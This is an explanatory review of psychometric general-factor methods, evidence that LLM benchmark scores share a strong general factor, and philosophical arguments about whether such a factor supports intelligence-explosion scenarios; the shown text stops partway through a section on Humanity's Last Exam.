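# Evidence for a general factor in AI capabilities and what it implies for self-amplifying intelligence

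## What is a general factor?

A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the shared variation in scores across a set of tests. Psychologists first found one, which they call g, in human mental test scores in 1904. More recently, researchers have looked for the same pattern in AI systems, because language models that score well on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) tend to score well on others. Where the pattern holds, a single number for each model summarizes most of the differences in their scores.

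In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. Those machines could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Some versions of the argument treat intelligence as a single quantity that a system can use to increase its own intelligence. Whether a general factor measures that quantity depends partly on how researchers compute the factor.

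### Correlation and the positive manifold

A general factor is calculated from the correlations between tests. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of scores go together. To compute it, a researcher standardises each test's scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, which gives every test an average of 0 and a variance (the average squared distance from the average) of 1. The correlation is the average, across test-takers, of the product of their two standardised scores. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the scores have no straight-line relation. Its square is the share of variance in one test that a straight-line prediction from the other captures, so a correlation of 0.6 corresponds to 36%.

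The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, calculated such correlations for boys at a preparatory school. The six measures were four examination results, the boys' rank in music, and their ability to tell apart two nearly identical tones.

| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
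| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every entry is positive, and the average is about 0.61. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. The sample was tiny (the pitch figures rest on 22 boys), but the pattern has replicated very well. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) describes a re-analysis of more than 400 twentieth-century studies by the psychologist John Carroll. He found positive correlations throughout, even in data from researchers who had reported no general factor.

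Spearman's explanation was that different intellectual activities are "variously saturated with some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". In modern terms, each standardised score is the test-taker's standing on a common factor multiplied by a number specific to the test (its loading), plus a remainder unrelated to the other tests. The loading is usually between 0 and 1, and in this simple model it equals the correlation between the test and the factor. Its square is the share of the test's variance that the factor accounts for.

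The model can be tested. If two tests share only one factor, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings on it. French should then correlate more strongly than English with every other subject, and by the same ratio each time. In Spearman's table the ratio is 1.06 for classics, 1.05 for mathematics, 1.20 for pitch and 1.12 for music. That is a fairly good fit for so few boys, though the higher ratios for pitch and music could mean that more than one factor is involved.

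### Four tests, worked by hand

Suppose four tests all correlate with one another at 0.6. Their scores are standardised to a variance of 1, so the total variance is 4. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sum of the four scores with the largest variance. The squared weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights would always give a larger variance. The four tests are interchangeable in this example, so the best weights are equal, and each is one half.

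The variance of a plain sum of the four scores is 11.2. The tests' own variances contribute 4, and the correlations between them contribute 12 × 0.6 = 7.2, because there are six pairs and each counts twice. Halving every weight divides the variance by four, to 2.8. More simply, adding any one test's variance to its correlations with the other three gives 1 + 3 × 0.6 = 2.8.

This figure is the first eigenvalue. Eigenvalues are formally properties of the correlation table, but here an eigenvalue can be read as the amount of variance a component holds. The first component holds 2.8 out of 4, or 70% of total variance. PCA then finds the next-largest component that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until there are as many components as tests. In this example the remaining three eigenvalues are 0.4 each, so all four add up to the total variance of 4, as they must.

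Factor analysis starts from the same table and gives a different answer. It tries to explain only the variance that the tests share, called common variance, and sets aside the variance unique to each test, including measurement error. The four loadings are equal and the product of any two is 0.6, so each loading is √0.6, or about 0.775. The factor therefore accounts for 60% of the variance in each test, 60% of the total variance, and 100% of the common variance.

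The same correlations yield 70%, 60% or 100%, depending on the method and the total used as the denominator. The first component is larger than the factor because it also includes some of the variance specific to each test, and it includes more when there are fewer tests. For k tests that all correlate at r, the first component's share is r + (1 − r)/k. Twelve tests correlating at 0.6 would give 63%, compared with 70% for four tests. Four uncorrelated tests would still give 25%.

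The gap is just as visible in real data. Cox, Ritchie and colleagues (2019), in *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank*, analysed four cognitive tests from a large British health study. The first principal component accounted for 55% of the variance. A factor analysis of the same tests gave loadings of 0.55, 0.63, 0.53 and 0.79 (ignoring the minus sign on the last, a timed test in which a higher number means slower performance). The average of their squares is 0.40, so the general factor accounted for 40% of the total variance. The size of a general factor also depends on the people in the sample, not only on the tests. When Cox and colleagues corrected the scores for age and sex, the share fell to 32%. Their participants were between 44 and 81 years old, and a sample that varies so much in age will show some shared variation for that reason alone.

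### How many factors?

PCA always returns as many components as there are tests, and most of them are usually noise, so researchers need a rule for how many to keep. The Kaiser rule keeps every component whose eigenvalue is above 1, on the reasoning that a useful component should account for more variance than a single test. It is easy to apply and is the default in many software packages, but in simulations it often keeps too many components. One reason is that even if the tests had no true correlation, a sample of fifty test-takers would show small correlations by chance, which push the largest eigenvalues above 1.

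Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, estimates how large an eigenvalue chance alone would produce. The researcher generates random scores for the same number of test-takers and tests, or shuffles the real scores within each test to remove any link between tests. After computing the eigenvalues of many such data sets, the researcher keeps only the components of the real data whose eigenvalues are larger than the corresponding random ones.

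Neither rule reliably detects a second factor that is strongly correlated with the first. Suppose again that there are four tests, two of mathematics and two of language. Tests in the same subject correlate at 0.8, and tests in different subjects correlate at 0.5. The first eigenvalue is 1 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.8, or 70% of total variance, the same as in the earlier example. The second is 1 + 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.8, so the Kaiser rule discards the second factor even though the battery plainly measures two kinds of skill. Parallel analysis would discard it too, because the second eigenvalue of random data is close to 1 in a large sample.

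There are two common ways to describe such a battery. A model with correlated group factors has one factor for mathematics and one for language, and lets the two correlate, in this case at 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. In a bifactor model, every test loads on one general factor and on the factor for its own group, and the factors are uncorrelated. Here the general factor accounts for 50% of total variance (62.5% of common variance), the group factors account for 30%, and the remaining 20% is specific to single tests. A reader who saw only the figure of 70% for the first component could not tell this battery from the one with a single factor.

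Human test scores look more like the second battery. Deary and colleagues describe a three-level hierarchy, with individual tests at the bottom, domains such as memory, reasoning and speed in the middle, and g at the top. Tests correlate most strongly within their own domain, but the domains also correlate with each other.

### The human figures

Correlations between varied human mental tests average about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in test performance. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, take these figures from earlier reviews as the benchmark for comparison with AI. The two ranges are consistent because, when the tests share only one factor, its share of total variance is close to the average correlation. Deary and colleagues put g at about 40% of total variance when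 a diverse battery is given to people with a wide range of ability. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g Found in 31 Non-Western Nations*, found that the first factor explained an average of 45.9% of the variance across 97 samples totaling 52,340 people. The standard deviation across samples was 12.9 percentage points, so a single study well outside the 40 to 50% range would not be unusual.

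The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that g was a necessary product of the statistics. Deary and colleagues reject this, and the arithmetic above supports them. The method always produces a first component, but that component need not explain more than 25% of the variance of four tests or have only positive loadings. Those features come from the positive manifold, which is an empirical finding about people's test scores.

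### From people to models

To apply the method to AI, researchers treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. They put the scores in a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) builds such a table from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks. Krakauer considers only pairs of benchmarks for which at least five models have both scores, and counts the results as a positive manifold if every such pair correlates positively. The general factor is the first principal component. A model's score on this factor is the sum of its standardised benchmark results, each multiplied by that benchmark's weight.

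Only 42% of the cells in Krakauer's table have a score, because old benchmarks drop out of use and new ones did not exist when early models appeared. The main analysis therefore covers 19 models and five benchmarks. With so few benchmarks, the first component would hold 20% of total variance even if they were uncorrelated. It is also unclear what counts as one test-taker. Ilić and Gignac began with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, but many were slight variants of each other. They removed near-duplicates until 591 were left.

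Ilić and Gignac's analysis of those 591 models on 12 tests shows how much judgement the tools leave to the user. They expected four group factors beneath a general one, but that model produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then pointed to a single factor, though they note that the procedure picks the wrong number in about a quarter of cases. A one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.814 on an index where they wanted at least 0.95, and a two-factor model gave one test an implausible loading of 1.07. They settled on a bifactor model, with a general factor for all 12 tests and one group factor for the tests of knowledge and reading. They also let three pairs of tests correlate for reasons outside either factor. The squared loadings on the general factor add up to 7.87, and dividing by 12 gives 65.6% of total variance. That is a large share, but its exact size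 depends on a model they chose after others had failed, and another reasonable choice could change it by a few percentage points.

A general factor also does not measure how capable the models are. If every model gained ten points on every benchmark, the correlations, eigenvalues and loadings would stay the same. Ilić and Gignac point out that computer scientists usually use "artificial general intelligence" to mean a level of ability, often the human level. Psychologists use "general" to describe a pattern of differences, which could appear among weak systems as easily as among strong ones.

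### A summary or a cause?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in a battery of tests, from psychological g, a single capacity inside the test-taker that explains why the tests correlate. Psychometric g is well established in humans, but psychological g is still a hypothesis, and Deary and colleagues say that what g means is not known. Spearman excluded the nature of the common function from the scope of his 1904 paper.

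Psychologists call the two readings "reflective" and "formative". *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes a reflective factor as a real attribute that causes performance on the tests, and a formative factor as a result of that performance, just as an average is a result of the numbers that go into it. Most models of human intelligence treat g as reflective, but this is an assumption, and a good fit to the data does not establish it.

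The four tests that correlate at 0.6 may all depend on one ability, but they could also correlate without one. Suppose, following an idea the psychologist Godfrey Thomson put forward in 1916, that there is a very large pool of small skills, and that being good at one has no bearing on being good at another. Each test draws on a random 60% of the pool and counts the skills equally. Any two tests then have about 60% of their skills in common, and their scores correlate at about 0.6. The first eigenvalue is again 2.8 and the loadings are again 0.775, although no single ability exists. Raising a single ability would raise all four scores at once, whereas with the pool, the same result would require improving a great many skills.

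## What must intelligence be for it to amplify itself?

In an intelligence explosion, the thing that grows would also drive the growth. The simplest equation for this is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is some ability that AI systems use to build better AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which A rises, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The growth exponent, p, determines how strongly that speed depends on A.

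Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the doubling before it. Suppose the first one takes a year:

| p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | 75 years |
| 1 | equally long | 10 years |
| 2 | half as long | just under 2 years |

When p is below 1, A rises without limit but its percentage growth rate keeps falling. When p is 1, the percentage rate is constant and growth is exponential. When p is above 1, growth is hyperbolic, and doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time (two years in the last row).

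Exponential growth can be slow. The philosopher David Thorstad points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a thousandfold increase at 2% a year takes almost 350 years. Hyperbolic growth always becomes fast eventually, but it cannot continue, because no real quantity can become infinite. One of Thorstad's examples is a 1960 model of world population, in which continued hyperbolic growth gave an infinite population by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

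### Chalmers's argument

Good stated his argument in a few sentences. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) divided it into premises so that opponents would have to choose which one to reject. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

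1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore, there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Every line also includes the qualification "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest in building such systems, and deliberate prevention.

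For the first premise, Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine that people will eventually be able to emulate. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. The second premise depends on how people first build AI. Some methods are easy to extend. For example, a better learning algorithm or more training should produce a more intelligent system. Brain emulation may not be easy to extend, since a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original, but Chalmers expects emulations to help researchers find a method that is easy to extend.

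The third premise describes the explosion. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, and suppose it is more intelligent than its creator by some factor δ. If AI₁ can create a system that exceeds it by the same factor, and each later system can do the same, the sequence eventually passes any level of intelligence. With a δ of 1.1, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations.

This step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He suggests the thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, or if more intelligent systems are not better designers. It could also fail if returns diminish, so that a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every generation would then improve on the last, but the total gain would be only about 21%.

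The proportionality thesis describes growth per generation, so growth over time also depends on how long each generation takes. If every generation takes equally long, a constant factor gives exponential growth, or p = 1. Faster growth requires the generations to get shorter. Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which AIs design computer chips and run on the chips they design. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, then three months, so the infinite series would take four years in total. Chalmers treats this "speed explosion" as logically separate from an intelligence explosion, though the two would work well together.

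### The explosion without intelligence

So far the argument has assumed that intelligence exists and that systems can be compared by how much of it they have. Chalmers knew that many researchers reject this, so he also gave a version that does not mention intelligence. It assumes there is a self-amplifying capacity G, meaning that an increase in G brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with G. It also assumes that humans can create systems with more G than they have, and that some capacity H that people care about goes up with G. If all this holds, then absent defeaters, G explodes and H rises with it. In Chalmers's example, G is programming ability and H is some specific reasoning ability.

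The formal version requires much more of G than of H. Each system has a positive value of G, and G′ is the highest G among the systems it could create. G′ must rise at least in proportion to G for as many generations as the explosion requires. The condition on H is only that, for any level of H, a high enough G guarantees it. The argument would still work if a hundredfold increase in H required a thousandfold increase in G.

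Chalmers loosens the conditions further by requiring the correlations to hold only within some class of systems, not in every system anyone could build. He also allows G to lead to H indirectly, by giving a system the capacity to create systems that have H. For example, being good at design probably does not make a system happy, but it might help the system create happy ones.

*The singularity overview and framework* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, concludes that the dispute over whether g exists is a red herring. That seems right for G, because programming ability could amplify itself whether or not people's test scores have a general factor. But evidence about general factors in AI does bear on the link between G and H. Chalmers says that how far cognitive capacities correlate is a substantive open question, and warns that correlations found in humans may not hold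 in artificial systems.

In a 2012 commentary on Chalmers's paper, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter complained that it had not addressed what it could mean for intelligence to explode. He wanted a more careful account of intelligence that distinguished it from speed. Chalmers agreed in his reply that the line between the two is hard to draw. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond any human, even if it used no new ideas. He proposed separating gains in speed from gains in algorithms and stipulating which of them count as intelligence. That is good enough for the logic of the argument, but the choice matters for measurement, because doubling a model's speed doubles the work it can do in a day without changing its score on an untimed benchmark.

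Chalmers answered critics who thought that AI would lack understanding by saying that his argument would still work if "understanding" replaced "intelligence" throughout. But the proportionality thesis would then have to be true of understanding, and substituting the word doesn't make it true. A teacher in one of his audiences offered a parody that illustrates the problem. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a "superteacher" could teach even better teachers, leading to a "teaching explosion". Chalmers replied that a teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching. So even a skill that includes training others in that skill need not lead to an explosion. None of the 26 commentaries focused on the proportionality thesis. Chalmers found this mildly disappointing because he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it.

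### Are more able systems proportionately better designers?

Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is a comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. He considers the difference in their design capacities relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing important.

Thorstad objects that the example comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence that returns stay high through a long series of improvements. He also objects that the example switches from intelligence to design capacity. Many of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was and much worse at designing computers. Using "design capacity" throughout would avoid the switch, but then the example no longer works, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines could design anything, or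 that the gap in design capacity between Turing and the average person was small. Chalmers replies by repeating the claim that small differences in design capacity lead to large differences in what gets designed, which I don't find a good answer.

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of AI systems will increase, that the increase will accelerate, and that it will lead to a fundamental break in human history. He grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent idea, but disputes the claims about its growth. One reason he gives is that good ideas tend to get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies spent vastly more on research. Another reason is that bottlenecks can limit growth. If nine-tenths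 of an algorithm's work can be sped up and the rest cannot, the whole algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

These are good reasons to expect p to fall as A rises, but they do not establish that p is below 1. The semiconductor figures show a steep fall in output per unit of research, but AI systems that did research would also increase the amount of research, and growth models that include research inputs have to weigh these two effects against each other.

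### Bostrom's formula

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expresses the rate of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort going into the system, adjusted for quality. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise intelligence by one unit.

The fraction becomes the growth equation once the system does most of the work of improving itself. If its optimization power is proportional to its intelligence, constant recalcitrance gives p = 1. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear (p = 0). If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, p = 2. Thorstad reports that in one of Bostrom's models, the first doubling of intelligence takes 7.5 months, a thousandfold gain takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at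 18 months. The growth rate therefore depends on how recalcitrance changes. Thorstad accepts that recalcitrance might be low for a while, such as just after the first brain emulation, but sees no reason to think it would stay low for long enough.

Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018) makes a different objection, that Bostrom uses "intelligence" in three senses: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a measurable quantity on a single dimension, and skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. According to Fodor, the argument for an explosion switches between the first two. It uses the first to conclude that a superintelligence would be good at building AI, since that is a cognitive task humans perform. It needs the second for the equation in which intelligence grows in proportion to its current level, because only a single quantity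 can go into that equation.

This leaves Bostrom with a dilemma. If intelligence is a mixture of many abilities, there may be no general way to increase it and no single variable to put in the equation. If it is one quantity, it can go in the equation, but a system could have a lot of it and still be useless at building AI. Fodor's example is a machine that passes IQ tests but cannot improve other machines.

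A commenter on Fodor's essay called the single quantity a red herring, since an AI could make progress on several variables at once. A simple model supports this. Suppose two skills, x and y, each improve only through the other, so that dx/dt = ay and dy/dt = bx. Both eventually grow exponentially at the rate √(ab), and the ratio x/y settles at √(a/b). Two separate abilities can therefore amplify each other, and after a while they behave like a single quantity. Chalmers also allows for this when he says that G and H could be "jointly self-amplifying". But the example depends on each skill improving the other. If AI research also needed a third skill that neither of them improved, that skill could limit progress, so the example only partly answers Fodor's worry about having many separate abilities.

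### Is there a single scale?

Some critics, including the technology writer Kevin Kelly, reject the idea of a scale of intelligence. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly argues that intelligence is a combination of many types of thinking, so "smarter than humans" has no meaning. He says there is no scientific basis for ranking a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do. Kelly also expects trade-offs, because no design can be the best at everything, and he predicts that AI will bring many new kinds of mind rather than minds that rank ever higher on a single scale.

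Kelly's conclusion about the word "smarter" does not follow. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, points out that any major-league center fielder runs, throws and hits better than the post's author. The player is therefore better at the position, and nobody needs a formula that combines running with hitting to see this. But this kind of comparison can rank two systems only when one is ahead on everything.

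In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a more careful version of Kelly's point. They accept that systems can have more or less general intelligence, meaning the ability to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. But they deny that anyone can reduce this to a single number without making arbitrary choices about how much each goal and environment counts. If one model gives a system a score of 3.56, an equally plausible model gives it a very different score. They add that if intelligence has no linear ordering, then whatever grows exponentially in an intelligence explosion cannot be intelligence.

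The AI researcher François Chollet argues that general intelligence does not exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no problem-solving method beats random chance on average across all possible problems. In his view, human intelligence is specialised in being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being an octopus.

Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He points out that the theorem counts every possible problem equally, including those with no pattern to find, whereas the real world is full of patterns. He illustrates this with methods for predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal for a coin with that bias but poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession learns from the flips, giving heads a probability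 of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It can adapt to a coin with any bias, but if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, it only learns to give heads a probability of about one third. A human would soon notice the pattern and predict nearly every flip. Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no real computer could run, would find any pattern that a short program can produce.

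Each of these methods works in a wider range of worlds than the one before, so "more general" means something, and I think this answers Chollet's use of the theorem. But the ordering gives only a rough scale. Yudkowsky calls it informal and says that it appears "for large enough milestones". We could not use it to determine which of two language models with different strengths is more general, or by how much.

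### Four demands

These disputes are about four different things, and a capacity could meet some of the demands without meeting the others.

One possible requirement is that systems can be ordered by how much of the capacity they have. Another is that there is a single thing a developer or an AI can change to raise abilities across the board. The first doesn't guarantee the second. Countries can be ranked by the size of their economies, for example, but no single policy makes all economies grow. Chalmers's argument doesn't need the second requirement, and in his reply he says that he would expect more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods.

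The capacity must also include skill at building AI, or reliably come with it. Good's machine has this skill by definition, since it surpasses humans at every intellectual activity. If the capacity is defined in any other way, whether it brings the skill is a factual question, as Turing's contemporaries and Fodor's IQ-test machine show.

Finally, describing the growth of intelligence requires a unit of measurement. Chalmers admits that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure. If a measure A grows exponentially, its logarithm grows only linearly. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions about intelligence well enough. But people have few intuitions about what it would mean to be twice as intelligent as Einstein.

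The same difficulty affects the evidence against an explosion. Thorstad cites findings that exponential increases in computing have produced only linear gains in performance, including in Elo ratings for chess and Go. But every 400 points of Elo multiply the odds of winning by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. Chollet wrote that no complex real-world system grows by a constant factor in each period, and Yudkowsky replied that world GDP does. GDP is a fair counterexample, but economists can add up cars and haircuts because both have prices, and abilities do not.

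The versions of the argument differ in which of the four they need:

| Version | One ordering | One lever | Skill at building AI | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Only that the machine beats humans at everything | No | Yes, by definition | To call it an explosion |
| Chalmers, with intelligence | Yes | No | Yes, by the proportionality thesis | Yes |
| Chalmers, with G and H | For G and H separately | No | Yes, by the choice of G | For G only |
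| Bostrom | Yes | In effect, as all effort raises one quantity | Yes, once the system improves itself | Yes |
| AI research and a correlation | For skill at AI research | No | Yes, by definition | Only to say how fast |

The version in the last row is the weakest. It takes skill at AI research as the capacity and assumes that systems with more of it can build systems with more still. It doesn't require general intelligence to exist. For the result to matter outside AI research, other abilities have to improve too, so their correlation with research skill must persist as systems improve. A correlation among existing models is some evidence that it will, but not conclusive evidence, because an AI trying to make its successors better researchers might find a method that didn't improve their other abilities. Even then, as Chalmers notes, an excellent researcher might be able to build separate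 systems with those abilities.

The weakest version also implies the least. It allows successive gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which compound to a total of only about 21%. Ruling out such a limit requires a claim about p, and therefore units of measurement.

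## Do models that do well on one benchmark do well on others?

In the large comparisons published so far, models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on most others, and this tendency is stronger in models than in people.

### The founding study

Ilić and Gignac took their 591 models from those developers had uploaded to Hugging Face by the first half of 2024. Most were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Six of the 12 tests covered knowledge and reading, and five covered mathematics. The last was HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short text. All 66 correlations between the tests were positive, ranging from 0.35 to 0.99 with an average of 0.73. Loadings on the general factor averaged 0.81, and the highest (0.96) was for a set of questions on statistics, algebra and econometrics.

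To stop near-copies from inflating the correlations, Ilić and Gignac used a clustering algorithm to find groups of very similar models, and then treated models with similar names and equal parameter counts as copies. This removed 85% of the models they started with.

An earlier paper, Ilić's *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), had no such filter. It analysed 1,232 models, whose scores correlated at 0.84 on average, and found one factor that explained 85% of total variance. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) mistakenly attributes that figure to the 591-model study, which found 65.6%. Duplicates may not explain the whole difference between the two results, because the tests and the statistical model also changed. In Ilić's paper, 19 of the 22 tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Nine of the 12 tests in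 the 591-model study also use MMLU questions, so that set of tests is less varied than it looks.

This lack of variety helps explain why the one-factor model fitted poorly. If a single factor produced all the correlations, the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings on that factor. The tests include two of language, HellaSwag and Winogrande, and two sets of school mathematics questions. Multiplying the correlation between the language tests by the correlation between the mathematics sets should give the same result as matching each language test with a different mathematics set and multiplying those two correlations, because both products contain the same four loadings. The first product is 0.95 × 0.65 = 0.62, but the second is only 0.37 × 0.60 = 0.22.

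The six tests of knowledge and reading correlate with one another at 0.94 on average, so they are nearly interchangeable. The five mathematics tests correlate with one another at only 0.64 on average, about the same as with the knowledge and reading tests (0.66). This is why the bifactor model needed a group factor for knowledge and reading but not for mathematics. Leaving out the 15 pairs within the knowledge and reading group lowers the overall average from 0.73 to 0.67, still well above the human figure of 0.45 to 0.50.

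Differences in subject don't explain all the weaker correlations. The lowest, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam. Both sets are short, and short tests usually have more measurement error, which lowers correlations. Across the six shortest tests, the average correlation is 0.63.

Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor. Across 577 models, Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 with parameter count, which leaves about 70% of the variance in factor scores unexplained by a straight line. The rank correlation was 0.62. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters, levelled off until about 20 billion, and rose slowly from 30 to 80 billion. Training data presumably matter too, but Ilić and Gignac did not have that information for enough models to check.

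### Newer models and other kinds of test

The models in that sample solved an average of only 18% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, so the results might not carry over to current systems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 newer models, using scores on 10 benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The benchmarks include graduate-level science, competition mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. Parallel analysis pointed to one factor, which accounted for 75% of total variance. Loadings on this factor ranged from 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-written questions, to 0.94 for the science benchmark GPQA Diamond.

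Other recent samples give similar or higher figures. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found that the first component explained 79.4% of total variance across 96 model configurations and 12 benchmarks. Krakauer's first component explained 90%, though in a much smaller sample.

Haznitrama and colleagues see the single factor as a limitation of current benchmarks, since it suggests that many of them measure the same thing. They built a benchmark, NeuroCognition, from three tests that psychologists use on people. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker works out which piece completes a pattern. In the spatial working memory test, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any that must be empty. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker discovers a sorting rule that changes without warning. The factor analysis does not include these tests because only 10 models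 took them.

Among those 10 models, the overall NeuroCognition score correlated at 0.86 with the average of 11 standard benchmarks. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.97, so the true relation could be moderate or almost perfect. The image version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the same average, though this estimate is also very uncertain and the true value could be as high as 0.68. Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model, solved 49% of these puzzles, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 28% and people average 81%. The low correlation is still a reason to doubt that a factor calculated mostly from text benchmarks covers visual puzzles.

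*AGC-Bench* (Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same pattern in creative work. It ran 83 models on 67 datasets and averaged the results within six areas: brainstorming, problem solving, science and technology, stories, figurative language, and humour. The first eigenvalue was 4.89 out of 6, or 81.5% of total variance, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.78 between areas. Averaging over many datasets probably raised this figure because it cancels out some of the noise and peculiarities of individual tests. AI models graded 24 of the datasets, so shared preferences among the graders might also have produced some of the correlation, but a single factor appeared even among the datasets scored by formula.

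Creativity scores correlated less strongly with abilities outside the battery. Their rank correlation was 0.62 with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and 0.55 with puzzles about letter sequences in scrambled alphabets, where memorised answers help little. The pattern therefore extends to creative tasks, but a model's knowledge score only roughly predicts how well it will do on them.

### How strong is a correlation of 0.73?

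The research organisation Epoch AI compared 15 benchmarks two at a time, using rank correlations. These depend only on the order of the models, so they are less sensitive to the way scores bunch up as a benchmark becomes too easy. The median was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Epoch's description of its method once gives the last two figures in reverse, but the summary in Epoch AI's newsletter confirms this order.)

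If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.73 means that a model that beats another on one benchmark also beats it on the second about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for unrelated benchmarks. The same calculation gives 80% for benchmarks in the same category and 75% for those in different categories, so rankings predict each other almost as well across categories as within them.

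These correlations still leave plenty of room for exceptions. With a Pearson correlation of 0.73, the average in Ilić and Gignac's study, a straight-line prediction from one test explains 53% of the variance in another and reduces the typical prediction error by only about a third. A median also doesn't show how much the correlations vary. Even the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from several dozen benchmarks into one capability score, correlates with individual benchmarks at anywhere from 0.46 to 0.96.

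The rank correlation for any one pair of benchmarks can be unreliable, because some pairs have only five models in common. If two benchmarks ranked five models at random, their rank correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median across pairs is more reliable, though it comes from overlapping sets of models.

Predictions of a model's score on one benchmark improve when they use its scores on several others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found that two numbers per model explained over 90% of the variation in the parts of the data with no missing scores. Using a model's scores on five benchmarks, their method predicted its other known scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The median error rose to 4.8 points for 27 newer models when the method used only data from before each model's release. Both errors are fairly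 small, since running the same benchmark with different testing software can change a score by more than five points.

### Do eight subjects make eight abilities?

If abilities in different subjects were largely separate, that should also show up within a single broad benchmark. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has eight subject areas, including mathematics, chemistry and the humanities. In *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, Sharma, Nadela and Matteson tested whether these areas measure different abilities, using a final dataset of 29 models and 428 text-only questions.

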